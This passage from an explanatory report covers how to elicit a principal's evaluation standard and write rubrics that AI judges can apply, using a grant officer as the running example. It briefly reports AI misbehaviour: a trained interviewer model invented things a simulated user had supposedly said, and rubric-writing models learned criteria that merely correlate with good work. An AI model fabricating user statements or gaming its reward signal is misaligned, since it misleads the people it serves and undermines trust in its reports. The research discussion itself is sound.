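2. **Compare.** A second model scores the prediction from 0 to 10 against the reviewer's comment and explains the score. A high score requires the same concern at the same level of detail.
3. **Revise.** A model studies each prediction alongside the criteria behind it. It adds missing criteria, splits broad ones, clarifies when each applies and merges duplicates.

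If a reviewer wrote "Who will repair these?" beside a paragraph on water pumps, but the model predicted a complaint about their price, a revision of the rubric might add a criterion about upkeep. Yoshida and colleagues ran ten rounds, kept the rubric that did best on a separate set of documents, and tested it on a third set.

| Method | Research proposals | Essays | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
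| No rubric | 3.00 | 7.98 | 2.90 |
| Initial rubric | 3.21 | 8.54 | 4.66 |
| Revised without linking each mismatch to its criteria | 3.32 | 8.60 | 4.78 |
| Full method | 3.42 | 8.71 | 4.93 |

Most of the average gain comes from the first draft, and the loop adds 0.27. The average also overstates how well the method works with real reviewers. Only the proposals and essays have comments from real reviewers, and the full method raised scores over having no rubric by 0.42 on the proposals and 0.73 on the essays. The gain on the proposals was about as large as the variation between runs. In the other seven tasks, an AI wrote the comments from existing criteria, which are probably more orderly than a real reviewer's habits. In one of these tasks, cybersecurity, the score rose from 1.18 to 7.43.

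The rubrics are still useful to read. For the proposals, which all had the same reviewer, the loop expanded five criteria to nine. One new criterion covered literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. In the six tasks with a reference rubric, an AI judge rated the learned rubric on how much of the reference it covered and how well it avoided inappropriate criteria. The loop raised the coverage rating by 1.17 points out of 10 and lowered the avoidance rating by 0.19, so it reduced deficiency but slightly increased contamination.

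Yoshida and colleagues gave the model the passage in every case, so the scores do not measure whether a rubric can identify which passages deserve a comment. Reviewers also tend to comment on what is on the page. If an application never mentions the residents, there may be no passage to attach the objection to, and community support could again be missing from the inferred criteria.

### Criteria from an AI's own comparisons

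A principal without a useful archive could let the AI judge first and then correct it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Attune, which has a language model compare about a quarter of all possible pairs of records and explain each verdict. The pairs are random, but they cover every record. Attune condenses the explanations into criteria and scores each record so that the scores contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. It then writes rules that describe each score. The first criteria therefore come from the AI's standard, and become the principal's only through the principal's corrections.

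Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried the system. Five added one or two criteria, and five deleted one to three. An emergency surgeon added age, because losing blood is more serious for a child. A teaching assistant added grammatical errors and strong openings to the criteria for essays. Someone scoring leases deleted an indemnity-clause criterion that applied to only one lease. The experts also changed scores and weights. One told the system to give less weight to the number of examples in an essay and more to persuasive reasoning. Another noticed that essays on the harms of computers were getting a 7 and essays on their benefits an 8, a kind of bias that is hard to spot in a list of scores.

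Most of the experts found the criteria exhaustive and rarely returned to them after first inspecting them. Some tried adding a criterion and were reassured when no record met it, but this shows only that the feature was absent from those records. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that Attune can find only dimensions that the records exhibit, and that the model's reasons are post-hoc rationalisations. People also tend to accept criteria that sound right, so the experts' quick trust is weak evidence that the list was good.

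In a separate test on 86 simulated emergency patients, Attune's scores matched the clinicians' 60 per cent of the time without feedback, compared with 36 per cent for an ordinary prompt. When both received written triage guidelines, Attune matched 86 per cent of the time and the ordinary prompt 78 per cent. The guidelines helped more than the comparisons did, so inferring criteria from cases is a poor substitute for a standard that experts have already written.

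### Bias, rival explanations and missing cases

Anything that learns from the officer's decisions will learn her biases too, but if the result is written out, she can read it and delete parts of it. If she deletes polish from the fitted equation and leaves the other weights alone, the equation's correlation with the foundation's standard rises from 0.84 to 1.40 / (√0.54 × 2) = 0.95. She could not do this with a model trained directly on her scores. She has to delete the weight after the regression, because if she removes the polish cue beforehand, the weight on feasibility may include some of polish's influence.

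This works only if she recognises the bias. She would strike out "prefers polished prose" at once, but might keep "presents a compelling vision", which could also reward polished prose. This risk is greater with Inverse Constitutional AI and Attune than with policy capturing, because a model words the criteria.

 

Several sets of criteria can also fit the same choices equally well, as Findeis and colleagues concede. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* tended to prefer answers that were both better and longer, so "prefer the more thorough answer" and "prefer the longer answer" would predict many of the same choices. This matters less to the officer than to a psychologist, because she wants a standard to use, not a true account of her past, and can keep the principle she endorses. But two principles that give the same results on old applications may give different results on new ones, particularly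 once applicants learn that longer applications do better. She can distinguish the two principles by comparing a short, thorough application with a long, empty one. Her archive may contain few such pairs, which is a reason to choose questions that test the difference.

Information missing from the archive is the hardest gap to fill. If every past application included a letter from a local organisation, the officer's scores cannot show how she would treat one without a letter, and a regression could not estimate a weight for it. If the foundation starts funding a new kind of project, the old scores may contain no information about what makes it succeed. The officer also rated past projects before anyone knew how they would turn out. If she scored the clinic highly and the wells poorly, a method that reproduced her ratings perfectly would repeat both mistakes.

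## Choosing questions to learn a principal's preferences

The officer's archive may have no short, thorough application to compare with a long, empty one, but a colleague or a language model could write both and ask her to choose. This is an example of preference elicitation, which means learning what someone wants by asking questions or offering choices, usually to fit a model of their preferences. It is a common method in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. People will answer only a limited number of questions, so much of the research is about which one to ask next.

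### The choice model

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, use a standard model of how people choose between two options. Each option has a list of features, such as an application's scores for need and community support, and the person has a weight for each feature. The probability that the person prefers A to B is a logistic function of the weighted difference between their features:

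P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)

Here a₁ and b₁ are the values of the first feature in A and B, and w₁ is its weight. Suppose the officer gives need a weight of 2 and community support a weight of 1. If A is one point better on need and B is one point better on support, then d = 2 − 1 = 1, and she chooses A with probability 0.73. If A is one point better on both, d is 3 and the probability rises to 0.95. If d is 0, she is equally likely to choose either.

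The model therefore predicts that her choices will be inconsistent when two applications have similar scores and almost always consistent when the scores are far apart. A feature with the same value in both applications cancels out, so her choice gives no information about its weight. Like the regression in policy capturing, the model adds features up, so it needs extra terms for rules in which the effect of one feature depends on another.

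### What a question is worth

Before asking anything, a program can list the sets of weights that the officer might have and give each a probability. Entropy measures its uncertainty in bits. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

An answer is informative if it lowers this number. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so the program averages over the possible answers y to a question q, according to how likely each one is:

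Expected information gain = H(w) − Σ P(y | q) × H(w | y, q)

It then asks the question with the highest expected gain.

Suppose the officer's past choices have only two possible explanations. Either she prefers thorough applications or she prefers long ones. The program assigns these equal probability, so the entropy is 1 bit. The table compares three questions the program could ask, assuming her answers always follow her real preference.

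| Question | If she prefers thorough ones | If she prefers long ones | Entropy afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and thorough, or short and empty? | Picks the first | Picks the first | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Short and thorough, or long and empty? | Picks the first | Picks the second | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two that are equally long and equally thorough? | Picks either | Picks either | 1 bit | 0 bits |

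The first question is useless because both explanations predict the same answer. Her answer to the second shows which explanation is right. The third is also useless, even though nobody can predict her answer, so a program that always asked the question with the least predictable answer could waste her time.

Real answers are less reliable. If each explanation predicts her answer to the second question only 90 per cent of the time, one answer raises the probability of the explanation it supports from 50 to 90 per cent. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits. She would have to answer several such questions before the program could identify the right explanation with confidence.

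However, bits do not measure importance. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, point out that asking job candidates whether they would relocate and asking whether they prefer coffee to tea can each yield one bit, but a recruiter cares about only one of the answers. Decision theorists therefore value an answer by how much it would improve a later decision. The officer could do this roughly by estimating, for each question, how many grants would go to different applicants if she answered the other way.

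### Language models as interviewers in 2023 and 2024

Someone has to supply the features before a program can calculate any of this. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used no feature list in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They had GPT-4 interview people and then predict their later judgments from the transcript, a method they called Generative Active Task Elicitation. The model asked open questions in one version and yes-or-no questions in another, and in a third it invented edge cases for the person to judge.

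They tested it with 388 people on three subjects: which online articles someone would want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each person spent up to five minutes with one method and then judged new cases. For comparison, some people wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted. For the article task, others labelled articles drawn at random or chosen to cover a range of topics.

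The interviews predicted people's judgments better than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three subjects, though the advantage was statistically clear only for articles and email addresses. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and usually less so.

In the email task, predictions based on the written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. This could be chance, but some people had described rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted one ending in .edu. Asking about an invented case can expose this kind of mismatch before the AI judge starts work.

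The 2024 study by Handa and colleagues, who included all four members of the earlier team, put explicit weights back in. Their system works in six steps:

1. A language model lists ten features that might matter in the subject, such as whether an article discusses science.
2. It ranks them by likely importance, and the program allows a wider range of weights for the features at the top.
3. The program searches the possible comparisons between options with two features each, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
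4. The language model turns that comparison into an ordinary question, with an invented example of each option.
5. The program uses the answer to update the probabilities of different weights.
6. It predicts the person's choices between real articles.

The full system predicted choices between news articles better than the alternatives did, with about 40 people in each condition. When a language model made the predictions instead, open questions did far better than paired ones, so the best kind of question depended on how the answers would be used. Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly, which is consistent with the findings on the stockbrokers' stated weights.

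Both studies used GPT-4, gave people five minutes and mostly dealt with everyday tastes. They showed that a language model could conduct such an interview. A foundation's standard is a harder subject than everyday tastes, but models have improved a lot since then.

### Work since 2025

Better models have not automatically been better at asking people about their preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of leading models in which 29 per cent of attempts to do this led to a response that suited the person less well than a generic one.

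Their own system, CAPE, first uses many complete sets of preferences to learn which ones tend to go together. It then asks a new person questions about 5 of 15 criteria and predicts the rest. If someone rejects a conversational tone, for example, CAPE next asks about formal definitions. Bose and colleagues scored the responses from 0, for one written without knowledge of the person, to 100, for one written with full knowledge of their preferences. CAPE averaged 80.8, and a model trained by trial and error to ask questions averaged 68.5.

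A system that asked no questions and assumed everyone had average preferences scored about 75.5 across the same four subjects, so CAPE's five questions added only about five points. Choosing them adaptively saved roughly one question compared with choosing them at random. Most of the benefit came from knowing what people generally want. That knowledge is useful for an assistant serving millions of people, but the officer is trying to state what her own foundation wants. If the program filled the gaps in her answers with other funders' preferences, it would mix their standards into hers.

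*ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2025) comes closest to what the officer needs because it produces a rubric. It trains a "manager" model to question a stakeholder before any work begins and to write weighted criteria from the answers. A "worker" model then uses the rubric to do the task. The stakeholder can read the criteria and change them or their weights without retraining anything.

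Masters and colleagues used 219 office tasks, such as preparing reports and spreadsheets, and kept 44 for testing. Experts had written a rubric for each task, usually with 9 to 12 criteria, and a simulated stakeholder used that rubric to answer the manager's questions. The manager learned first from example dialogues and then from practice, earning a higher reward when its own rubric led to work that scored well on the experts' rubric. The table gives the average score on the experts' rubric, first for a single attempt and then for the attempt the system picked as the best of eight.

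| Rubric that guided the work | One attempt | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| From dialogue, after learning from examples | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| From dialogue, after practice as well | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| The experts' own | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With eight attempts, the trained manager's rubric closed about 70 per cent of the gap between using no rubric and using the experts' own rubric. Without a rubric, picking from eight attempts was no better than taking the first, so the rubric was mostly useful for recognising good work.

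The questions' contribution is less clear. In a second test, Masters and colleagues measured how closely each rubric's ranking of eight attempts matched the experts' ranking, with 1 as a perfect match. An untrained model that wrote its rubric from the task description, without dialogue, scored 0.80. The manager scored 0.81 after learning from examples and 0.87 after practice. Nobody trained a manager equally hard without dialogue, so part or even most of the gain over the untrained model could come from practice at writing rubrics.

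The simulated stakeholder also makes the problem too easy, because it answers from a standard that experts have already put into words, while much of the officer's standard is tacit. In 2023, Li and colleagues tried replacing people with simulated ones. This worked well for articles and email addresses but not for moral judgments, and funding decisions are probably more like moral judgments.

ARCANE's training penalizes burdening the stakeholder with questions, counting one hard question as much as two medium ones or ten easy ones. This spares the stakeholder effort, but the hard questions may be the ones that reveal the tacit part of the standard. Masters and colleagues raise a different concern, that the manager could learn criteria that merely correlate with good work. A rubric might reward a long appendix, for instance, because careful applicants tend to attach one.

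Other researchers add criteria from pairs of outputs while a model is in training, as in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025).

### Missing features and leading questions

Expected information gain does not help the program find features missing from its list. Suppose the list omits community support, and two applications differ only in that respect. The program represents them identically, so it predicts that the officer is equally likely to choose either, whatever her weights. Asking her to compare them therefore has an expected information gain of 0 bits, which gives the program no basis for choosing that question. Even if her answers to other questions made the program certain of every weight, the list would still omit community support. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that their system works with a fixed list.

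Open questions can help because the answers may include things nobody thought to ask about. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports that AI-led interviews on public opinion brought out considerations and arguments that a comprehensive set of standard questions had missed. The officer could do such an interview first, add anything new to the feature list, and then let a program choose comparisons.

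The interviewer still decides which answers to follow up. De Lima and Yang asked 11 openly available models, most of them small by current standards, to judge whether 142 arguments were worth pursuing for each of 71 debating topics. The models agreed when an argument clearly belonged to a topic but often disagreed otherwise, and for most pairs the scores correlated at only 0.20 to 0.60. So two AI interviewers might both ask the officer about need, but only one might go on to ask who will repair the pumps. Interviewing her with two models would show how much the resulting criteria depend on the choice of model.

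Leading questions cause contamination more directly. "How much extra credit should an innovative project get?" assumes that it should get some. The officer will probably name a figure, and innovation will enter the rubric even though she never raised it. Wording matters even without such an assumption. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares human and AI choices between transplant patients, warns that framing and answer format can affect both sets of choices.

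A participant in the 2024 study complained that the chatbot ignored much of what they had said, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Worse, Bose and colleagues found that when a simulated user was talkative and cooperative, the model trained by trial and error invented things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the user played along.

People may not notice when an interviewer steers them. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* rated the AI above the midpoint for impartiality, but a question can lead someone without seeming unfair. Li and colleagues checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed people's later judgments and found no sign of it. That is reassuring about people's opinions, but a leading question can still put a criterion into the transcript without changing anyone's mind. A colleague could mark whether the officer or the AI first mentioned each criterion in the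 transcript. The last question in the script, about which applications should gain or lose, would help test the AI's suggestions.

### Comparison with job analysis

Job analysis and preference elicitation can both end in a list of weighted criteria, but they start from different evidence.

| | Job analysis | Preference elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Several people who have done or seen the work | Usually the principal or someone speaking for the principal |
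| What they answer about | What people did and what happened as a result | Which real or invented option they prefer, and sometimes why |
| What comes out | Tasks, incidents, cues and criteria with examples | Weights, a transcript or a rubric |
| What a third party can check | Whether an incident happened and supports the criterion | Whether the result predicts the person's other answers |
| How it becomes deficient | People do not report rare tasks, slow changes or automatic skills | The model lacks a feature, or the questions run out |
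| How it becomes contaminated | Fashion, conformity and a wish to look good shape the reports | Leading questions, wording and the program's assumptions shape the answers |

I think the most important difference is what a third party can check. If a criterion about upkeep rests on the village wells, an auditor can visit the villages and check whether the pumps work and who repairs them. If it rests on a weight of 0.3 fitted to the officer's choices, the auditor can only ask her to choose again. A rubric from ARCANE is easier to inspect, and evaluators may agree on whether an application meets each criterion, as Chen and colleagues require, but neither shows that the criterion belongs in the rubric.

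Job analysis can also show that the principal is mistaken, as the empty clinic did. Elicitation would only record the principal's preference for letters from mayors.

Preference elicitation, like policy capturing, can use invented cases to separate good planning from good writing, which often occur together in real incidents. It can also address questions about values, such as whether the foundation should help a few people a lot or many people a little. Collecting more incidents won't settle such a question, so the foundation has to ask someone with the authority to decide.

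*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure that combines the two. Interviewers show senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, specific pieces of AI work. They ask what the practitioners noticed, how one piece compares with another and what would have changed their verdict, as in the critical decision method. They then look for standards that recur across practitioners, so that no one person's views dominate. The officer could use this procedure with real applications and a few invented ones, as long as she included colleagues who had seen finished projects.

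### Can a fitted preference model be the standard?

The foundation could skip the written criteria and evaluate its AI judge against the fitted model, counting the judge as correct when it ranks applications the way the model predicts the officer would.

There is a reasonable case for this, because the weights are explicit, they apply in the same way to every application, and anyone can test them on new choices. In the 2024 study, the weights predicted people's choices better than their own rankings of the features did. People may also accept such models as fair representations of themselves. In *WeBuildAI*, members of a community built computational models of their own views, which voted on their behalf to set a policy. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs.

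Confidence is weak evidence, though, because people can be wrong about their own judgments, and the form of the model may not match how they think. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the public about which patient should receive a kidney. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum does not capture. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their decisions. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeated some comparisons between patients over several sessions and found that models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions. A foundation that fitted one model to a single session would therefore not know whether another session would have produced different predictions.

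Defenders can fairly reply that these are faults of particular models. An analyst can add thresholds, repeat questions and let people say they cannot decide. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, support the last change. They distinguish indifference, where nothing favours either option, from conflict, where strong reasons favour both. A forced choice hides this difference. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed.

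Flanigan and Si also identify a problem that better questions of the same kind cannot fix, because some priorities concern the whole set of decisions. Suppose the foundation wants no more than a third of its grants to go to the capital. The officer cannot apply this rule when choosing between equally good applications from the capital and a rural district unless she knows where the other grants are going. If she picks the rural one because the capital usually does well, the program may infer that she values rural projects more, and favour them even in a year when they have already won most of the money. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases cannot reveal the strongest priorities of this type, even to someone who suspects they exist. They propose asking people to state such priorities directly and using them to interpret the comparisons.

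*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a more basic objection, arguing that an AI should be held to the standards appropriate to its role. On this view, people's choices are only data for learning those standards, so a model that faithfully reproduced the officer's taste for polished prose would be flawed.

For recommending articles, a person's preferences largely are the standard, so a fitted model may be enough. In grant-making, the foundation has to be able to tell the officer, as well as the AI, that a judgment was wrong, so it should use the fitted model as evidence when it writes its criteria and keep the written criteria as the standard. The foundation would need to write down the limit on grants to the capital separately, because a judge that scores one application at a time cannot apply it. The officer would have to check the limit herself once she has the full ranking.

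## Writing criteria that an AI judge can apply

The foundation's standard now exists as lists from the officer and her colleagues, incidents from finished projects, cues from interviews and weights from her choices. An AI judge needs statements it can check against an application without asking the officer what she meant.

### One requirement per item, in words that stand alone

In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic write rubrics to test what AI models know about their dialects and customs. The speakers had to put one requirement in each item and split any item that joined two conditions with "and". If the officer writes "The budget is realistic and covers maintenance", an AI judge can't give a single correct verdict on a realistic budget that leaves out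 maintenance.

Each item also had to include the facts needed to apply it. A writer would put "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" instead of "Mentions the capital of Canada". If several answers were acceptable, the writer listed them in the item. Likewise, "The project is in a priority district" is usable only if the officer names the districts.

An applicant should lose points for an error only once. *SoK* notes that German examination law forbids examiners to penalise mistakes that follow from an error they have already penalised. If an applicant miscounts the villages that need a pump and repeats the wrong number in the budget and timetable, the judge should deduct points for the count, then assess the budget and timetable as if the count were right.

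German examiners also may not mark a defensible, well-argued answer as wrong because it differs from the model solution. For the officer, this means stating the requirement without prescribing how to meet it. A monthly household fee paid for repairs to the wells, but the district's budget could also fund them. *SoK* recommends giving credit for alternative approaches and flagging unforeseen ones for a person to review. However, it found no study that had tested an AI grader on alternative answers or follow-on errors.

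### Evidence the judge can see

A judge that reads only the application cannot verify that "the team has run similar projects", but it can check whether the application describes such a project. The officer should therefore word the item as "the application describes a similar project the team has run" and have a colleague verify the claim when it matters.

*SoK* also proposes that the judge quote a passage for each verdict, so that a program can confirm the passage is in the document. This catches invented evidence, but a real quotation may still fail to support the verdict.

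Sometimes the application gives too little information to judge an item. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes grading software that lets the judge answer "cannot assess". The user decides whether to skip such an item, give it no points, give it partial credit or treat it as failed. Suppose an application meets six of ten equally weighted items, fails two and leaves two unclear. It scores 75 per cent if the officer skips the unclear items and 60 per cent if she gives them no points. Skipping would reward applicants for leaving out unfavourable information, so she should do it only when the gap isn't their fault, for example when a page failed to upload.

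### Yes-or-no or graded scoring

AI judges seem to agree with people more often on yes-or-no items. Rao and Callison-Burch had a judge assess 100 artificial chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87 per cent of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness, it matched 38 to 58 per cent of the time, though it was usually within one level. Factual accuracy may simply be easier to judge than helpfulness, so the difference does not show that the yes-or-no format improved agreement.

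*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared grading with three verdicts and with two on the same criteria. People and AI judges marked each of 2,593 criteria, written for 101 research questions, as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. The study measured agreement between them with macro F1, which averages the scores for each verdict so that a common verdict doesn't dominate. A perfect score is 1. Agreement was 0.53 to 0.57 with three verdicts and 0.72 to 0.76 when "partly satisfied" counted as "not satisfied". But if all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.33 with three and 0.50 with two, so much of the improvement could come from having fewer options.

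Yes-or-no scoring is still a sensible default because it makes the officer decide where the threshold is. She should add a middle level only if it could change a funding decision and she can describe what belongs in it.

### Penalties for known errors

A list of requirements gives credit for what is present, so a false or harmful statement may cost nothing. Rubric writers deal with this by adding items that subtract points:

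Score = (points earned − points deducted) / maximum points

Abdoli and colleagues give an example about the colloquial Iraqi names for two banknotes. Under the rubric, an answer could earn 37 points for the correct names, their origin, staying on the subject and authentic dialect. One model earned none of these points and lost 26 for six errors, including giving a word for 250 dinars as the name of the 25,000-dinar note. Its score was (0 − 26) / 37, or −70 per cent. Autorubric's minimum score is zero, so it would not distinguish a misleading answer like this from one that is merely useless.

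The experts in the Arabic study wrote the penalties after reading each answer, so answers were graded against different lists. This is useful for diagnosing a model's mistakes but would be unfair to grant applicants, so the officer should set her penalties before a round opens. Penalties also affect long documents more. One model often gave the right term but lost points on the explanations it added, because it could earn only a limited number of points but could be penalized for any number of errors.

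### Rewriting "a credible team"

Suppose the officer's draft rubric contains the item "The team is credible". Two reviewers could both accept this sentence and disagree about every application. She could rewrite it in seven steps:

1. She looks through old files for what made her trust or doubt a team. Three things recur, so she writes, "The team has relevant experience, has filled the key roles and has committed partners."
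2. She splits the sentence into three items, because a team can meet one of these requirements and fail the others.
3. She replaces words that depend on her own knowledge. "Relevant" becomes "the same kind of service in a rural area". "Key roles" becomes the project lead and the person who manages the money, which need separate items. She leaves out the people who do repairs because her criterion on upkeep already covers them.
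4. She ties each item to the page. "Has experience" becomes "The application describes an earlier project", and the judge must quote the description.
5. She looks for good applicants whom the wording would exclude. A village cooperative may never have held a grant, so she counts voluntary work and the experience of partner organisations.
6. She chooses the scoring. Experience gets three levels, because a vague account of earlier work is worth something to her. The other items need only a yes or a no.
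7. She adds a penalty for an error she has seen before, a partner's letter that contradicts the application.

| Item | Scoring |
|---|---|
| The application describes an earlier project in which a named member of the applicant's or a partner's staff helped to provide the same kind of service in a rural area. Voluntary work counts. | 0: no such project; 1: a project, but not what the person did; 2: the project and what the person did |
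| The application names the person who will lead the project. | Yes or no |
| The application names the person who will manage the project's money. | Yes or no |
| Every partner with a task in the work plan has agreed to that task in a letter or signed statement. | Yes or no; skip if there are no partners |
| A partner's letter contradicts the application about what the partner will do. | Penalty if yes |

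She decides not to penalise letters with identical wording, although it once helped her spot a bad application. An honest applicant may have given every village the same template, so the judge should flag these letters for a phone call.

The rewriting also split one item about key roles into two, which doubles its influence unless she halves the points for each. She may still doubt the credibility of a team that meets all five items, and if she can't explain why, that part of her judgment is missing from the rubric.

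### How far careful wording helps

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known case of experts writing criteria on a large scale. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, or almost ten per conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 of these criteria to grade Google's AI-written answers to medical searches. It reports that physicians had written 85 per cent of them for individual conversations and that 30 per cent described content to avoid.

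*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 as a judge. It agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another. Both rates ranged from 55 to 75 per cent. Physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of the cases they graded. These figures cover only 34 criteria that many conversations shared, so they may not apply to the thousands written for single conversations.

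Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8 per cent. The remaining 81.8 per cent depended on the particular case or was unexplained. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but these problems explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to the odds. Collecting the right facts on the application form may therefore help the officer's reviewers agree, but neither the form nor the wording of the criteria will remove most disagreement.

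Sharma and colleagues tested wording more directly by adding short examples in brackets to their criteria. They report that agreement between people and AI judges rose by 3 to 4 points for yes-or-no verdicts and 2 to 3 points for three-way verdicts, but the scores they list show gains of 1.2 to 2.8 and 2.5 to 3.6 points respectively. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar gain when they had a model mark chemistry answers. Its accuracy rose from 78.0 to 80.7 per cent after it saw five answers with the correct verdicts.

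Agreement fell by 15 to 22 points when Sharma and colleagues had a language model rewrite the criteria with more qualifiers and examples. They suspect the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. The longer criteria may have looked more precise, so the officer should compare any rewritten item with her own version before accepting it.

Some criteria are hard to apply because they rely on knowledge that the writer has not put into words. One item in the banknote rubric required "authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing", which a native speaker recognises without a list of features. In the Arabic study, the scores of five AI judges differed from the experts' by an average of 10.2 to 13.0 percentage points. For each judge, the difference was 1.8 to 4.8 points larger on cultural questions than on linguistic ones. Abdoli and colleagues attribute this to the implicit knowledge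 that cultural questions require.

That explanation is plausible but not well tested. Abdoli and colleagues labelled each criterion as explicit or implicit, but they compared kinds of question and left the comparison between explicit and implicit criteria for later work. Only one expert graded each answer, so some of the difference may come from the experts' inconsistency. Still, an item such as "The applicant understands the village" has the same weakness. The officer should either describe the signs of understanding she looks for or leave the item to a colleague who knows the area.

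### Nine ways a rubric fails

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine common faults in rubrics, based on experts' criticisms of 85 rubrics. The list is called RIFT. The table applies it to the officer's rubric and matches the faults with the older ideas of deficiency and contamination.

| Failure | Example in a grant rubric | Main effect |
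|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The plan is convincing." | Inconsistent scores, and contamination by the judge's taste |
| Ungrounded verification | "The prices are correct", without a price list | Inconsistent scores |
| Several requirements in one item | "The plan is realistic and well costed." | Inconsistent scores, and no credit for meeting one part |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about community support | Deficiency |
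| Rigidity | "Households pay a monthly fee for repairs." | Contamination |
| Redundancy | "The goals are clear" and "The goals are easy to understand." | Distorted weights |
| Hackability | One point for every letter of support | Contamination and deficiency |
| Misalignment | "The method is new", in a programme for proven methods | Contamination |
| Miscalibrated weights | The page limit counts for more than need | Distorted weights |

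The match is imperfect because faulty wording often makes scores inconsistent before it makes them deficient or contaminated. Hackability makes scores both deficient and contaminated. For example, counting letters leaves out whether residents want the project and rewards an applicant's skill at collecting letters.

To test whether measurements could identify these faults, Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics for office work and computing tasks. They made eight versions of each rubric, each with a different fault in half of the criteria, for a total of 480. Another 240 versions had lighter or heavier damage. They tested faulty weights separately.

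They then calculated 17 measures for each rubric, including the number of items, how much the items overlapped, and how essential a panel considered them (the content validity ratio). On the 480 rubrics, a simple statistical model used changes in these measures to identify the fault 75.0 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, a leading AI model, identified the fault 56.7 per cent of the time by reading the rubrics directly.

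The statistical model had an easier task than Claude. It used the change in each measure from the undamaged original, and it only had to choose which of eight faults was present. Claude did not have the original and also had to recognise undamaged rubrics, which it did only 18 per cent of the time. Someone reviewing a new rubric has no undamaged original either, so the 75 per cent figure does not show how well the measures would work in practice.

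The expert panel was also simulated, with GPT-5.5 inventing five experts for each task from its instructions and judging the criteria in their place. RIFT likewise treats a criterion as missing only if the instructions call for it. If the officer forgot community support in both her instructions and her rubric, the simulated experts might well miss it too.

A bad edit can raise one of the measures, average relevance. When Aich and colleagues merged separate criteria, average relevance rose because each merged item related to more of the task. A program that edited rubrics to raise this measure would therefore produce the bundled items that the writing rules forbid. The list of faults is more useful to the officer than the measurements, because a colleague can check each item in her draft for each fault.

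### Experts, models or both

Having experts write criteria takes a lot of time. Sharma and colleagues report that ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours for each question and its criteria. Three people wrote and reviewed each set. The project defined an expert as someone with a strong scientific or technical background who was good at designing such tasks, and did not require them to specialize in the question's subject.

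Knowing a subject is evidently a different skill from turning that knowledge into usable rubric items. In the study by Yang and colleagues, legal experts both wrote and reviewed the rubrics that did badly against paired choices.

A language model can write criteria in seconds. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which a model reads the task, outlines what a strong answer needs, lists likely failures and writes four to seven separate questions. The procedure gives the model no examples of what the principal prefers.

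*RubricBench* (2026) found that AI judges did worse with criteria they had written themselves than with human-written ones, and that more computing time did not close the gap. Chen and colleagues report that human criteria raised accuracy by an average of 27 per cent in this test. The models' criteria tended to emphasise format and length and to neglect whether a task was feasible. A rubric with those priorities would be nearly the opposite of what the officer needs, because she wants to fund feasible plans and ignore polish. Newer models may choose better criteria, but they still could not learn this foundation's standard from a general description of grant-making.

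In a mixed approach, a model drafts the criteria and experts edit them. This saves time, and Chen and colleagues cite a study in which sharing a rubric made this way improved agreement between people. But experts may correct the drafted criteria without noticing that others are missing. Sharma and colleagues kept models out of the writing for this reason.

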